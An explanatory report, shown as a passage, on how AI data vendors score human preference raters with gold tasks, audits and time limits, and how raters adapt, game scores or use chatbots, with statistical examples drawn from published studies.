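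Reviewing every task is expensive, and AI models now do much of it. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that check each judgement against the project's rules and leave unusual cases to human experts. Other agents look for signs of low effort, for instance in how a rater interacts with the screen or in text that a language model probably wrote. Scale AI requires its checking agents to match expert human reviewers before it uses them, and it reports that AI developers accept 97% of its data on the first pass. The company is promoting its own product, and acceptance means only that a developer found nothing badly wrong with a batch, which is a much lower standard than 97% of the judgements being right.

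Audits are cheaper because a manager or client checks only a sample of tasks. Scale AI recommends 10–20%. For a rater with a five-minute AET, a 10% audit would cover about 35 of the week's 348 tasks. At the same rate, a Mercor expert who submits six long tasks a week would have roughly one audited every two weeks. It would take months to audit enough of that expert's tasks for a meaningful accuracy score, and the project may be over by then.

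Failing an audit doesn't necessarily penalize the rater directly, but audited tasks can become gold tasks. Scale AI's *Auditing on Rapid* describes how an auditor who has just accepted or corrected a task can turn it into an evaluation task. The system later removes other raters who do badly on such tasks. One auditor's opinion about a borderline pair can therefore become the correct answer for a whole project. Scale AI's *Quality Tab* includes an "Auditor Quality" report, but it only counts how many tasks each auditor reviewed, accepted and rejected. These counts show how strict each auditor is, but checking their judgments requires a second opinion. Another Scale AI platform, described in *Auditing Evaluations*, provides one through a second level of audit, and the rater and both auditors must be different people.

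### Twenty gold tasks a week

Small samples make all of these scores unreliable. If a vendor gives each rater 20 gold tasks a week and requires 97% accuracy, a rater has to get all 20 right, because one mistake lowers the score to 95%. A rater whose true accuracy is 97% passes in about 54% of weeks (0.97^20), and one whose true accuracy is 90% passes in about 12%. Over four weeks, the 97% rater has about a 91% chance of failing at least once.

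| Gold tasks | Mistakes allowed at 97% | 97% rater fails | 90% rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 46% | 12% |
| 30 | 0 | 60% | 4% |
| 50 | 1 | 44% | 3% |
| 100 | 3 | 35% | 0.8% |

Going from 20 gold tasks to 30 makes the better rater more likely to fail, because one mistake in 30 still gives a score below 97%. Adding more gold tasks soon screens out the weaker rater, but it does little for a rater whose true accuracy is right at the threshold. Lowering the threshold works better. With 100 gold tasks and a pass mark of 94%, the 97% rater fails only 3% of the time, and the 90% rater passes about 12% of the time, as before.

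A vendor can't add gold tasks freely, because it pays for each one and gets no new preference data from it. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* analyses this trade-off for workers estimating quantities such as prices. More control questions (gold tasks) give a better measure of each worker but leave less time for the questions the client wants answered.

The problem is even worse with preferences. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) imagine a rater who judges a share η (eta) of the pairs carefully and guesses at random on the rest. The probability that an expert checking the work agrees with the rater is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert tend to prefer the same response. If careful people, including the expert, split 75 to 25 on every pair, c is 0.25. The expert then agrees with a fully careful rater 62.5% of the time, and with a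 rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs 60% of the time. A check of 20 tasks is far too small to detect a difference of 2.5 points. If the split is 95 to 5, the figures are 90.5% and 82.4%, which are much easier to tell apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many judgements an expert would need to check in four real preference datasets. In three of them, the expert would need to check 100 to 500 per rater, at best, to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level. In the fourth, where most pairs were clear-cut, far fewer were enough. For a rater who does 1,000 comparisons a week, the vendor might need experts to check several hundred, at which point it could just pay them to do the rating. The researchers suggest showing raters some of the same pairs twice and scoring them on whether they give the same answer. This avoids arguments about taste and needs no expert, but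 a rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score.

The usual statistics also assume that raters don't change their effort in response to the test. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' model, a rater receives a bonus for passing and chooses how much effort to make. Raters well above the pass mark can make less effort and still pass, so they tend to ease off until they are near the mark, where the result is least certain. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance in who gets the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold tasks. Using four times as many gold tasks would cut the variance by a little more than half. If raters never adjusted their effort, it would fall exponentially with n.

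### Contesting a score

Under Appen's written procedure, raters who think a gold answer is wrong can contest the question and give a reason. The job's owner sees what share of raters missed or contested each question. If too many do, Appen automatically pauses the job and emails the owner, who can then change the answer, switch the question off, or mark it as valid despite the complaints. When an answer changes, Appen recalculates the scores of everyone who got it wrong, and raters who had failed because of the old answer can return to work.

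This appeal system is good but limited. The person who wrote the answer also decides the appeal, and a rater who is alone in objecting will probably fail, even if the objection is correct. If the owner has hidden the answers, raters can't contest a gold task because they don't know they have seen one.

When a reviewer sets the score, a rater may have to rely on a manager's goodwill. The Outlier worker was advised to submit more good work, but that doesn't help if the reviewer keeps applying the same mistaken standard.

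### Choosing raters in the first place

Requesters, the people who post jobs on marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, have to choose workers before they can score them. Rothschild and colleagues report interviews with 52 requesters in the United States between November 2022 and January 2023. Most were researchers, and 46 had used Mechanical Turk. Their jobs mainly involved labelling text or images, collecting data and testing AI systems. The interviews show that these requesters had little information to help them choose workers. They can't show how common each practice is, because the sample came partly from the interviewers' own contacts. Large vendors have also built more elaborate systems since then.

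Many requesters relied on a worker's approval rating, the share of past tasks that other requesters had accepted. One considered anything above 95% good, another required 98% and a third 99%. They also set a minimum number of completed tasks, ranging from 50 to 1,000. The requester who required 98% asked for only 50 tasks, so a newcomer with exactly 50 could have at most one rejection. Approval ratings also depend heavily on how strict the previous requesters were. One interviewee accepted nearly all work unless the worker had deliberately tried to spoil the data. A worker whose task was unfairly rejected may have to take very badly paid tasks to rebuild their rating.

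Some requesters paid extra for "Master" workers, a status Amazon awards using criteria it doesn't fully explain. One had worked out that this was cheaper overall because the results were much better. Another stopped paying extra after reading on a forum that ordinary filters would find the same people.

After the work came in, requesters also checked for pasted text, suspiciously regular answer patterns and failed attention checks. One requester kept a worker on partly because the annotations looked consistently good to him. Others compared answers with the majority answer or with a small set they had labelled themselves, much as vendors do.

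Rothschild and colleagues object that requesters apply these measures inconsistently and have no evidence that the measures reflect quality. The objection seems too broad for gold tasks, which at least test the work itself, but it fits approval ratings, gut feeling and minimum times well. One requester rejected work, leaving the worker unpaid, because it took far less time than his team had needed in trials. But someone who labels data all day will often be much faster than the person who designed the task. Raters can also get into trouble for working too slowly, for example on tasks with a five-minute AET.

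## What time pressure does to judgement

People generally make more mistakes when they decide faster, though how many more varies a lot. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. A requester who rejects work for arriving too fast assumes that speed means carelessness, while a vendor that sets a five-minute limit assumes that raters can hurry without doing much harm. Each assumption is right for some tasks.

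### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, a standard explanation of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, treats a choice between two options as a build-up of evidence. When a rater compares the warm and blunt answers to the panicking presenter, each thing they notice pushes them a little toward one answer, with some random noise. They choose when the total reaches a threshold. A rater in a hurry has a lower threshold, so they decide sooner, but the noise is more likely to lead them to the wrong choice.

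Li and colleagues, in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), give the formulas for a simple version:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-2au))

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au)

Here u is the strength of the rater's preference for A, a is the threshold, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as au grows. The model adds a fixed time for the rater to take in the two options.

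The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2au as the reward gap, so a reward model trained only on choices can't distinguish a weak preference from a hurried choice.

Suppose a careful rater would pick the warm answer 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. Halving the threshold reduces the odds to their square root, about 1.7 to 1, so the rater picks the warm answer only 63% of the time, but the decision takes 73% less time. Doubling the threshold instead raises the figure to 90%, and the decision takes 3.2 times as long. If a vendor replaced one careful rater with three hurried ones, their majority would pick the warm answer about 70% of the time, still less often than the careful rater, and the vendor would have to pay for the reading three times.

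Haste is much harder to detect on an easy gold task. If a careful rater gets the task right 99.9% of the time, halving the threshold only lowers that to about 97%, roughly the accuracy GlobalLogic demanded. The rater's accuracy score stays high while their choices on close pairs move substantially closer to chance.

In this model, the evidence favours the same option however long the rater looks, so haste adds only random error. That assumption seems reasonable for a single picture. With two long answers, though, a rater sees the length and layout at once but may find a factual mistake only after several minutes. If the early evidence favours the worse answer, most hurried raters will choose it, so their errors will be biased in the same direction.

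### Search results in 30 seconds

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) set out to measure how much a time limit reduces the quality of relevance judgements, and found that limits improved it. They hired workers in the United States and India to judge, on a four-level scale, how relevant news articles were to a search topic. They measured quality as agreement, using Cohen's kappa, with earlier grades from master's students in information studies.

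Maddalena's PhD thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full. In the first, workers had no time limit. Half of the judgements took 13 seconds or less, and three-quarters took less than about 27 seconds. Quality was highest for judgements that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds, and lower for very fast and very slow ones.

In the second experiment, the article disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds. American workers' kappa was 0.52 at 15 seconds and 0.39 at 3 seconds. It was 0.43 at 30 seconds, but those articles always came first, when workers were still getting used to the topic. The third experiment reused the articles from the first and gave workers up to 15 or 30 seconds for each. Kappa averaged 0.50 and 0.48, about the same as with no limit.

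The clearest improvement came in the fourth experiment, where workers had to look at each article for the full display time. Maddalena kept the total at 150 seconds per article, so a shorter display time allowed more judgements of each article. The table shows seven of the ten settings, with the first experiment for comparison.

| Seconds per judgement | Judgements per article | Kappa, United States | Kappa, India |
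|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Maddalena and colleagues recommend 25 to 30 seconds, but the figures vary a good deal. The first experiment used only 40 articles, so chance alone could easily move kappa by 0.1.

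The result is also weaker support for task timers than it looks. When workers set their own pace, three-quarters of the judgements took less than thirty seconds, so for most judgements the "limit" in the fourth experiment was a minimum that made workers slow down. A vendor's timer normally sets only a maximum. The experiment supports stopping raters from submitting too early at least as well as it supports task timers.

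Quality was lowest on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Maddalena suggests that time limits may suit general topics better.

### Ten images a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, designed a task so fast that mistakes were inevitable. Workers watched ten images a second and pressed the space bar whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. The researchers told workers in the instructions that nobody could catch every one. In an earlier trial, people took 378 milliseconds on average to react, so several more images had gone by when they pressed the key.

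To work out which image each key press referred to, the researchers showed the same images to five workers in different random orders. A statistical model assigned probabilities to the images shown about 400 milliseconds before each press, then combined the probabilities from all five workers. The image that came just after the dog for one worker appeared elsewhere in the stream for another, so only the dog had a high probability for all five.

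Of the images that the fast method labelled as matches, 97% were correct, the same as when three workers took their time. Total working time per image fell from 5.1 seconds to 0.5. The fast method found only 81% of the matching images, compared with 96% for the slow one, but using ten workers instead of five removed the difference. The fast method also worked for picking out news articles on a given topic. The articles averaged 105 words, and workers saw each for two seconds instead of the 14 they would have taken at their own pace. Of the articles they selected, 95% were right, against 96% for the slow method, although the fast workers again missed more.

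Most of these errors were in timing, and the random order kept them from falling on the same images. The method did badly where workers' errors fell on the same images anyway. When workers had to react to images without a dog, they caught only 31% of them, because ruling out a dog means searching the whole picture. Unusual examples also made up 72% of the matching images that workers missed, so a collection of dog pictures gathered quickly would have too few uncommon breeds, such as otterhounds.

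A rater who misses a mistake in an answer may well pick that answer, which puts a wrong choice into the preference data. This is harder to make up for than missing some dogs when collecting dog pictures, where a developer can label more images. Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't solve the problem, because it cancels out a habit of picking the first answer but not a habit of picking the longer one.

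### Response time as a measure of preference

Speed is a risk to the data, but it may also be a source of information, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, if each choice of A counts as 1 and each choice of B as -1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals u/a, the strength of the preference relative to the decision threshold.

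Li and colleagues use this ratio to learn more from each choice. Suppose 20 raters all choose A in two different pairs. The choices alone can't show which preference is stronger, but if the raters took half as long over the second pair, that preference is estimated to be twice as strong. In simulations built from three datasets of real choices and response times, adding the times made it easier to identify the option a person liked best. The times helped mainly when preferences were strong and added little for close pairs.

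Others have since applied the idea to reward models. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved that response times can greatly reduce the data needed, and tested their method on preferences between images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) offers a proof that choices alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new kind of rater, and that response times can supply the missing information. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), response times also make it possible to estimate the average preference of a mixed group without knowing which rater made which choice.

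The results with real chatbot answers are much less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared model answers and each pair got four judgements. It used agreement among the four as a proxy for the strength of a preference. The correlation between this agreement and response time was -0.05 overall and typically -0.08 within one rater's work, where -1 would mean that faster choices always went with stronger preferences. Response time correlated much more strongly with text length, at 0.47.

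Using raters' response times lowered the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, from 52.6% with ordinary training on choices to 47.2%. Replacing the times with random rankings gave 47.7%, so the times were about as useful as noise. Using agreement among the four raters raised the score to 55.6%. MultiPref's times also included answering extra questions and writing justifications, so a timer that covered only the choice might do better.

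Task timers could also distort the estimates. Because the ratio is u/a, a rater who halves their threshold, a, to keep up with a target would appear to have preferences twice as strong. A developer who gave more weight to fast choices could therefore give the most weight to the most hurried raters. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in paid online work, where people's attention varies.

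### Inconsistency and fatigue

Raters often disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were the least stable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better".

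People would agree with themselves 68% of the time if each choice had an 80% chance of matching their settled preference (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Under the drift-diffusion model, halving their thresholds would lower that chance to 67% and their self-agreement to 56%, close to the 50% they would get by guessing.

This calculation assumes that raters have settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't, and instead construct them on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, a longer time limit may help raters find factual errors but help much less with questions about values.

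Long hours may have some of the same effects as short limits. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches where two of the three began producing more runs of five or more identical labels. The sample is very small, but we would expect this pattern from raters who have stopped thinking about each item.

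*BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 Bangla memes, set a soft cap of 40 to 50 memes per rater per day. Beyond that, raters reported that their attention slipped and they struggled with subtle categories such as sarcasm. They worked six to seven hours a day with regular breaks, which comes to eight or nine minutes per meme. A rater with a five-minute AET would finish 45 tasks in less than four hours.

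### Comparing long answers

Published experiments that vary the time allowed for comparing two chatbot answers are hard to find. Wen and colleagues came close when they had people check a model's answers under time limits. Mostly, though, we have to judge how far results from simpler tasks apply to this one.

They probably carry over quite well to short answers on everyday subjects, where a rater can see everything that matters almost at once. Thirty seconds may be enough to choose between two brief replies to the panicking presenter. But a rater reading 240 words a minute covers only 120 words in that time, about a quarter of one 500-word answer. Researchers who need careful judgements of long texts allow far more time. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) gave raters up to three minutes to compare an AI-written abstract with the original, and up to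 eight to judge an AI-written critique of an article.

The drift-diffusion model also fits long answers poorly. In the model, a hurried rater decides faster but spends the same time reading. But reading two 500-word answers takes 4.2 minutes of a five-minute limit, so a rater who is running late can save much time only by skipping some of the text.

To confirm that an answer contains no factual errors, a rater has to check every claim. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of them false, and each takes 40 seconds to look up. A rater with 50 seconds left can check only one. If the subject is unfamiliar and all ten claims look equally plausible, the rater has about a 10% chance of picking the false one. A rater who knows the subject may notice that the false claim looks odd. Code is similar, because a rater can quickly see whether a program is tidy, but a bug may appear only when someone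 runs it on an unusual input.

A rater can see a response's length, confident tone and neat formatting straight away. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that time pressure makes people rely more on rules of thumb. Hurried raters are therefore likely to fall back on these cues, even when they don't intend to take a shortcut. Because all raters see the same cues, their mistakes will tend to agree, and a vendor that scores raters against the majority may not notice anything wrong.

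Zhi and colleagues' own experiment is closer to fact-checking than the work with search results and dogs. They gave 393 people a set of partly conflicting documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only near the end, and some not at all. People who began without it wrote much better essays with 30 minutes than with 10, while those who had it from the start gained little from the extra time. With 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start led to better essays.

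GlobalLogic's instruction to ask Gemini may therefore have been a sensible way to cope with its five-minute limit, although a longer limit and independent research would probably have produced better judgements. Writing an essay differs from choosing between two answers, so the comparison is rough. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the conditions, which suggests that raters may not notice when a short limit makes their work worse.

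## How raters adapt to targets and scores

Raters who hurry make more mistakes even when they are doing their best. They can also choose where to take care, and a rater with both a volume target and an accuracy score has good reason to reserve that care for work that somebody will check.

### The multitask model

Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for that. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained that most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. If a factory pays by the piece but can't judge quality, its workers may make more pieces and make them worse. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores similarly worried that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test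 to improve her own performance rating.

Applied to a rater, the pay rule might be

pay = b + v × tasks finished + q × accuracy score

where b is a fixed amount, v is the reward for volume and q is the reward for accuracy. In the main version of the model, effort costs the worker the same whichever part of the job it goes into, so each extra minute goes wherever it earns more. Suppose another minute spent on getting through tasks earns 40 cents, while another minute of checking facts adds 5 cents to the expected bonus. A rater who cares only about pay and effort will stop checking. Raising the pay per task makes the problem worse unless the vendor also raises q.

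A higher q is expensive when the score is unreliable. A rater whose true accuracy is 97% can easily fail a weekly check through bad luck, so a large bonus for passing makes the rater's income unpredictable, and people who dislike risk want compensation for that. In the model the compensation is

½ × r × q² × σ²

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the error in the score. Doubling the reward for accuracy therefore quadruples this cost.

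Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure quality, the less an employer should pay for quantity. A flat wage is sometimes best, provided people will do a reasonable amount of work without a reward for each piece. An employer can also restrict what else workers do with their time, as Mercor does when it pays by the hour and runs Insightful on their computers. This is usually easier to enforce in an office, so Holmstrom and Milgrom predict more performance pay for people who work at home, as many raters do.

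Hourly pay doesn't help much if raters also have to meet a target. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) that vendors that pay by the hour may still run their workforce like a call centre, with productivity quotas.

The prediction is too pessimistic about some raters. Chris, the television writer at Mercor, worked unpaid when he went over his target time, although he could have stayed within it by doing a worse job.

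### A 91% score for work that is 75% right

Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time when spending ten minutes on a task and 75% of the time when spending three. The rater recognises 80% of gold tasks, and spends ten minutes on each of those and three on every other task. The expected accuracy score is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%, but only 75% of the ordinary work is right.

The table compares this rater with two others, assuming that one task in ten is gold and that every task pays $2.

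| Rater | Average minutes per task | Pay per hour | Accuracy score | Ordinary work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on every task | 10 | $12 | 95% | 95% |
| Fast on every task | 3 | $40 | 75% | 75% |
| Careful only on recognised gold tasks | 3.6 | $34 | 91% | 75% |

With a five-minute AET and a 90% pass mark, the vendor would keep the third rater and drop the careful one for being too slow. A developer who treated the 91% score as the true accuracy rate would expect nine wrong choices in every hundred, but there would be 25.

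The result depends heavily on how many gold tasks the rater recognises, and also on whether they are willing to neglect the tasks they don't recognise. Someone who recognises half of the gold tasks would score 85%, and they would need to recognise 75% to average 90%. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) argues against gold tasks by assuming that workers can work out which tasks are gold and be truthful only on those.

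### Recognising gold tasks

Gold tasks are expensive to write, so a job has few of them and many workers see the same ones. Workers can exploit this by sharing information. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that flagged probable gold tasks for workers who did so.

The researchers first tested the plug-in on records from a real job in which 336 workers had labelled political texts. They simulated workers who spent time only on the questions it flagged and guessed at any gold task it missed. Once the plug-in had enough data, the simulated workers could finish in as little as a fifth of the original time, and their average accuracy stayed above the 70% pass mark. On a second, larger job, they saved about half their time and lost about 4% in accuracy. These figures assume that every worker on the job uses the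 plug-in. If only one in ten did, those workers would save almost no time.

Real workers behaved much better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues had 244 workers from 46 countries sort customer reviews of shoes and clothes by whether they mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some workers had no plug-in, some had one that flagged every gold task, and some had an unreliable one. Workers with the accurate plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions and less on the ordinary ones, but they got 89% of the ordinary ones right, compared with 66% for workers without it. The unreliable plug-in made no clear difference.

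The accurate plug-in probably didn't cause most of that gap. Workers in an earlier pilot got about 90% of the ordinary questions right, so the group without the plug-in seems to have been unusually weak. Still, there is no sign that knowing which tasks were gold made workers careless about the rest. Checco and colleagues suggest that the workers may have felt less stress once the test was no longer hidden.

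This is evidence against the invented example, but it isn't decisive. The workers got the plug-in from the people running the job and knew they were in an experiment. Their job was also short, while a rater with hundreds of tasks a week has far more to gain from cutting corners.

Vendors could make gold tasks harder to recognise by using more of them. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job if workers earn the minimum wage. Vendors could also look for people who spend much longer on gold tasks than on ordinary ones, but this might catch honest workers who take more care when they recognise a test.

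With preference data, a rater may not need to recognise gold tasks at all, since even hurried raters get most clear-cut pairs right.

### Guessing the answer that will pass

When a reviewer or a majority vote decides what is correct, a rater can raise their score by predicting that verdict instead of giving their own. Suppose 75% of raters and reviewers would choose the warm answer for the panicking presenter. A rater who prefers the blunt answer has a 25% chance of matching the reviewer by choosing it, and a 75% chance by choosing the warm one. If every rater correctly guesses the majority's view and follows it, they will all get perfect accuracy scores against the majority, and the developer will never learn that a quarter of them preferred the blunt answer.

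*AVeCQ* (2023), a design for an anonymous crowdsourcing system, acknowledges the same weakness. If rewards depend on a final answer calculated from all responses, workers may misreport their own responses to match it. The popular remedies it mentions are to pay everyone the same or to use only tasks with a publicly known true answer, which most preference tasks lack.

Raters can do this without being cynical, because someone whose work keeps coming back with corrections will learn what the reviewer likes. This is training if the reviewer is applying the developer's instructions well, but it goes wrong when the reviewer is mistaken or the question is a matter of taste. The former Outlier worker whose business expertise counted for little told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the projects were subjective, "but they like to say it is objective".

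### Accuracy in Chinese annotation centres

The most detailed account of how a whole workplace adapts to an accuracy figure comes from China. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on Zhang's nine weeks as an intern in a data annotation centre, 16 interviews, and more than 150 pages of field notes and online archives. The work included voice recognition and computer vision as well as generative AI, so only some of it resembled comparing chatbot answers.

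Clients typically required an overall accuracy above 95%. Zimo (a pseudonym), who had worked as both an annotator and a reviewer, had seen projects that required 98% and 99%, and explained that "accuracy means meeting clients' requirements". An annotator's work went to a reviewer, then to a quality inspector, then to the client's inspectors, who sometimes also tested it with algorithms. Data that failed at any stage could be sent back or cause the whole project to fail. Managers enforced the standard with pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining.

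A calculation shows why a target like this changes how people work. Suppose 90% of a project's items have an obvious answer and the other 10% are so ambiguous that two people agree on them only half the time. An annotator and a reviewer working independently will then agree on 95% of items. To reach 98%, they have to agree on four out of five ambiguous items, and working more carefully won't achieve that. They need a shared convention, whether it comes from the client's instructions, the reviewer's habits or a guess about what the client wants.

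Zhang and colleagues call the hidden work of removing this kind of ambiguity "precision labor". They found that workers often deferred to a machine's output as the likely truth to reach the required accuracy. An annotator who does this agrees with the client's algorithm more often, but the client learns less about where the algorithm is wrong.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a fuller version of the research in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*. Drawing on nine months of fieldwork, they argue that such accuracy is "performative rather than self-evident". The fieldwork is good evidence of what accuracy had come to mean to these workers, but it doesn't establish how many of their labels were wrong. A shared convention can also be sensible. If a client needs every half-hidden pedestrian labelled the same way, consistency may matter more than any one worker's opinion.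 Such a convention is much harder to defend when the client is paying to find out what people prefer.

### Skipping hard tasks

Some raters skip tasks because of time limits. Flat pay per task gives them another reason to skip hard ones, which take longer and so pay less per hour. Hettiachchi and colleagues studied work that varies in effort by having people draw a box around every face in a photograph. The photographs had up to 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number rose. The researchers suggest that workers on such jobs may do the easy items and skip the demanding ones. They compare the task to rating a product from its description, where the worker has to search the text for evidence before judging. A rater checking a long chatbot answer has to do a similar search.

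Skipping can also raise a rater's accuracy score without improving their judgement. In another invented case, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a rater gets 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. If the rater does every task, the score is 82.5%. If the rater skips four out of five hard tasks, gold tasks included, the score rises to 91%.

Skipping hard tasks may be good for the data if those tasks go to someone better qualified. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2016 payment scheme by Shah and Zhou designed to encourage workers to answer only when they are confident. But if skipped tasks return to a common pool, they may go to raters who don't notice what makes them hard.

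### Using AI to do the rating

Asking a chatbot saves time on almost any rating task. The first well-known estimate of how often online workers did this dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a detector on summaries written by ChatGPT and by people before ChatGPT existed. Using the detector, they estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the new summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. The margin of error was large because there were only 46 summaries.

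The researchers and others soon repeated the test on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI. The researchers then divided 720 people among nine versions of the task. Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when people were asked directly not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Workers' own reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 people with very strong signs of AI use, such as text copied along with parts of ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

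The AI-assisted summaries kept 40% of the key terms in the abstracts, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were also much more alike. When workers were asked directly not to use AI, the summaries that the detector classed as human kept fewer key terms. A vendor that scored these workers on key terms alone would have rewarded the ones who used AI.

These estimates are now out of date. AI models have since become far more capable and familiar, and summarising was a task that suited them even then. Unlike a summary, a choice between two answers gives a detector no text to examine, so a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks accordingly leaves little evidence except the time it took. If many raters ask the same chatbot, they will also agree with each other more often, which may raise a score based on agreement.

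### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Vendors now take raters' use of AI seriously. For a report published on 22 September 2026, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two of them said that people had lost their work for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor found no joy in the job and had "just needed a little boost". OpenAI declined to comment to Cox.

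Reviewers are supposed to catch AI use, but an internal document bars them from using AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. They also can't use AI for their own reviews, not even Grammarly or AI translation. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, too many em dashes and very fast work. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions to raters, who could then hide the signs. On Slack, contractors post examples and ask one another whether they are AI-generated, and one contractor says the answer is usually yes.

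Vendors treat fast work as a warning sign of chatbot use, yet they also push raters to work faster. A rater who is quick by nature or from practice may look much like one who is using a chatbot, while a chatbot user can avoid looking fast by waiting before submitting.

Even a fairly good test will produce many false accusations if most people are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 raters use AI, and that a speed check flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest raters. It will flag 80 AI users and 45 honest raters, so more than a third of those flagged will be honest. The advice to judge the overall pattern is therefore sensible, though it leaves a lot to the reviewer's discretion.

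It also matters who the developer is. GlobalLogic told its raters to ask Gemini, whereas using AI is grounds for dismissal on OpenAI's projects.

### Choosing at random

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random without paying attention, or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the model. The contractor had felt guilty about the work at first and wasn't sure the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people also rate the results.

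That doubt is probably justified for a lone saboteur. If careful raters pick the worse answer 25% of the time and one rater in a hundred always picks it, the overall error rate rises only to just under 26%. The damage would be greater if the saboteur did much of the work on one narrow subject, where there are few other ratings to offset the bad ones.

Gold tasks should also be good at catching this behaviour. Someone choosing at random between two answers has about a 6% chance of reaching a 70% pass mark on 20 gold tasks, which takes 14 correct answers, and almost no chance of getting 18 right. We don't know how this contractor stayed in work. The projects may have had few gold tasks, or the contractor may have been more careful when a test seemed likely.

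None of these accounts shows how common the behaviour is. Raters who do careful work and pass their checks have much less reason to contact a journalist. One of Cox's sources said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI, which could mean 1% or 10%. Dismissals are also a poor measure, because they leave out everyone who avoided detection and may include some innocent people.

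### The case for strict checks

Mercor defends its rules by saying that it hires experts "for their expertise and judgement". It told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. This is a strong argument, because AI judgements are so much cheaper than human ones that a developer who pays for a human judgement and unknowingly gets an AI one has wasted nearly all of its money. The developer may also use that judgement to check an AI judge, and wrongly conclude that the judge agrees with people.

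Strict checks also protect careful raters. In the invented example, the careful rater earned $12 an hour and the fast one earned $40. Without quality checks, the careful rater would have to speed up or accept much lower pay for better work.

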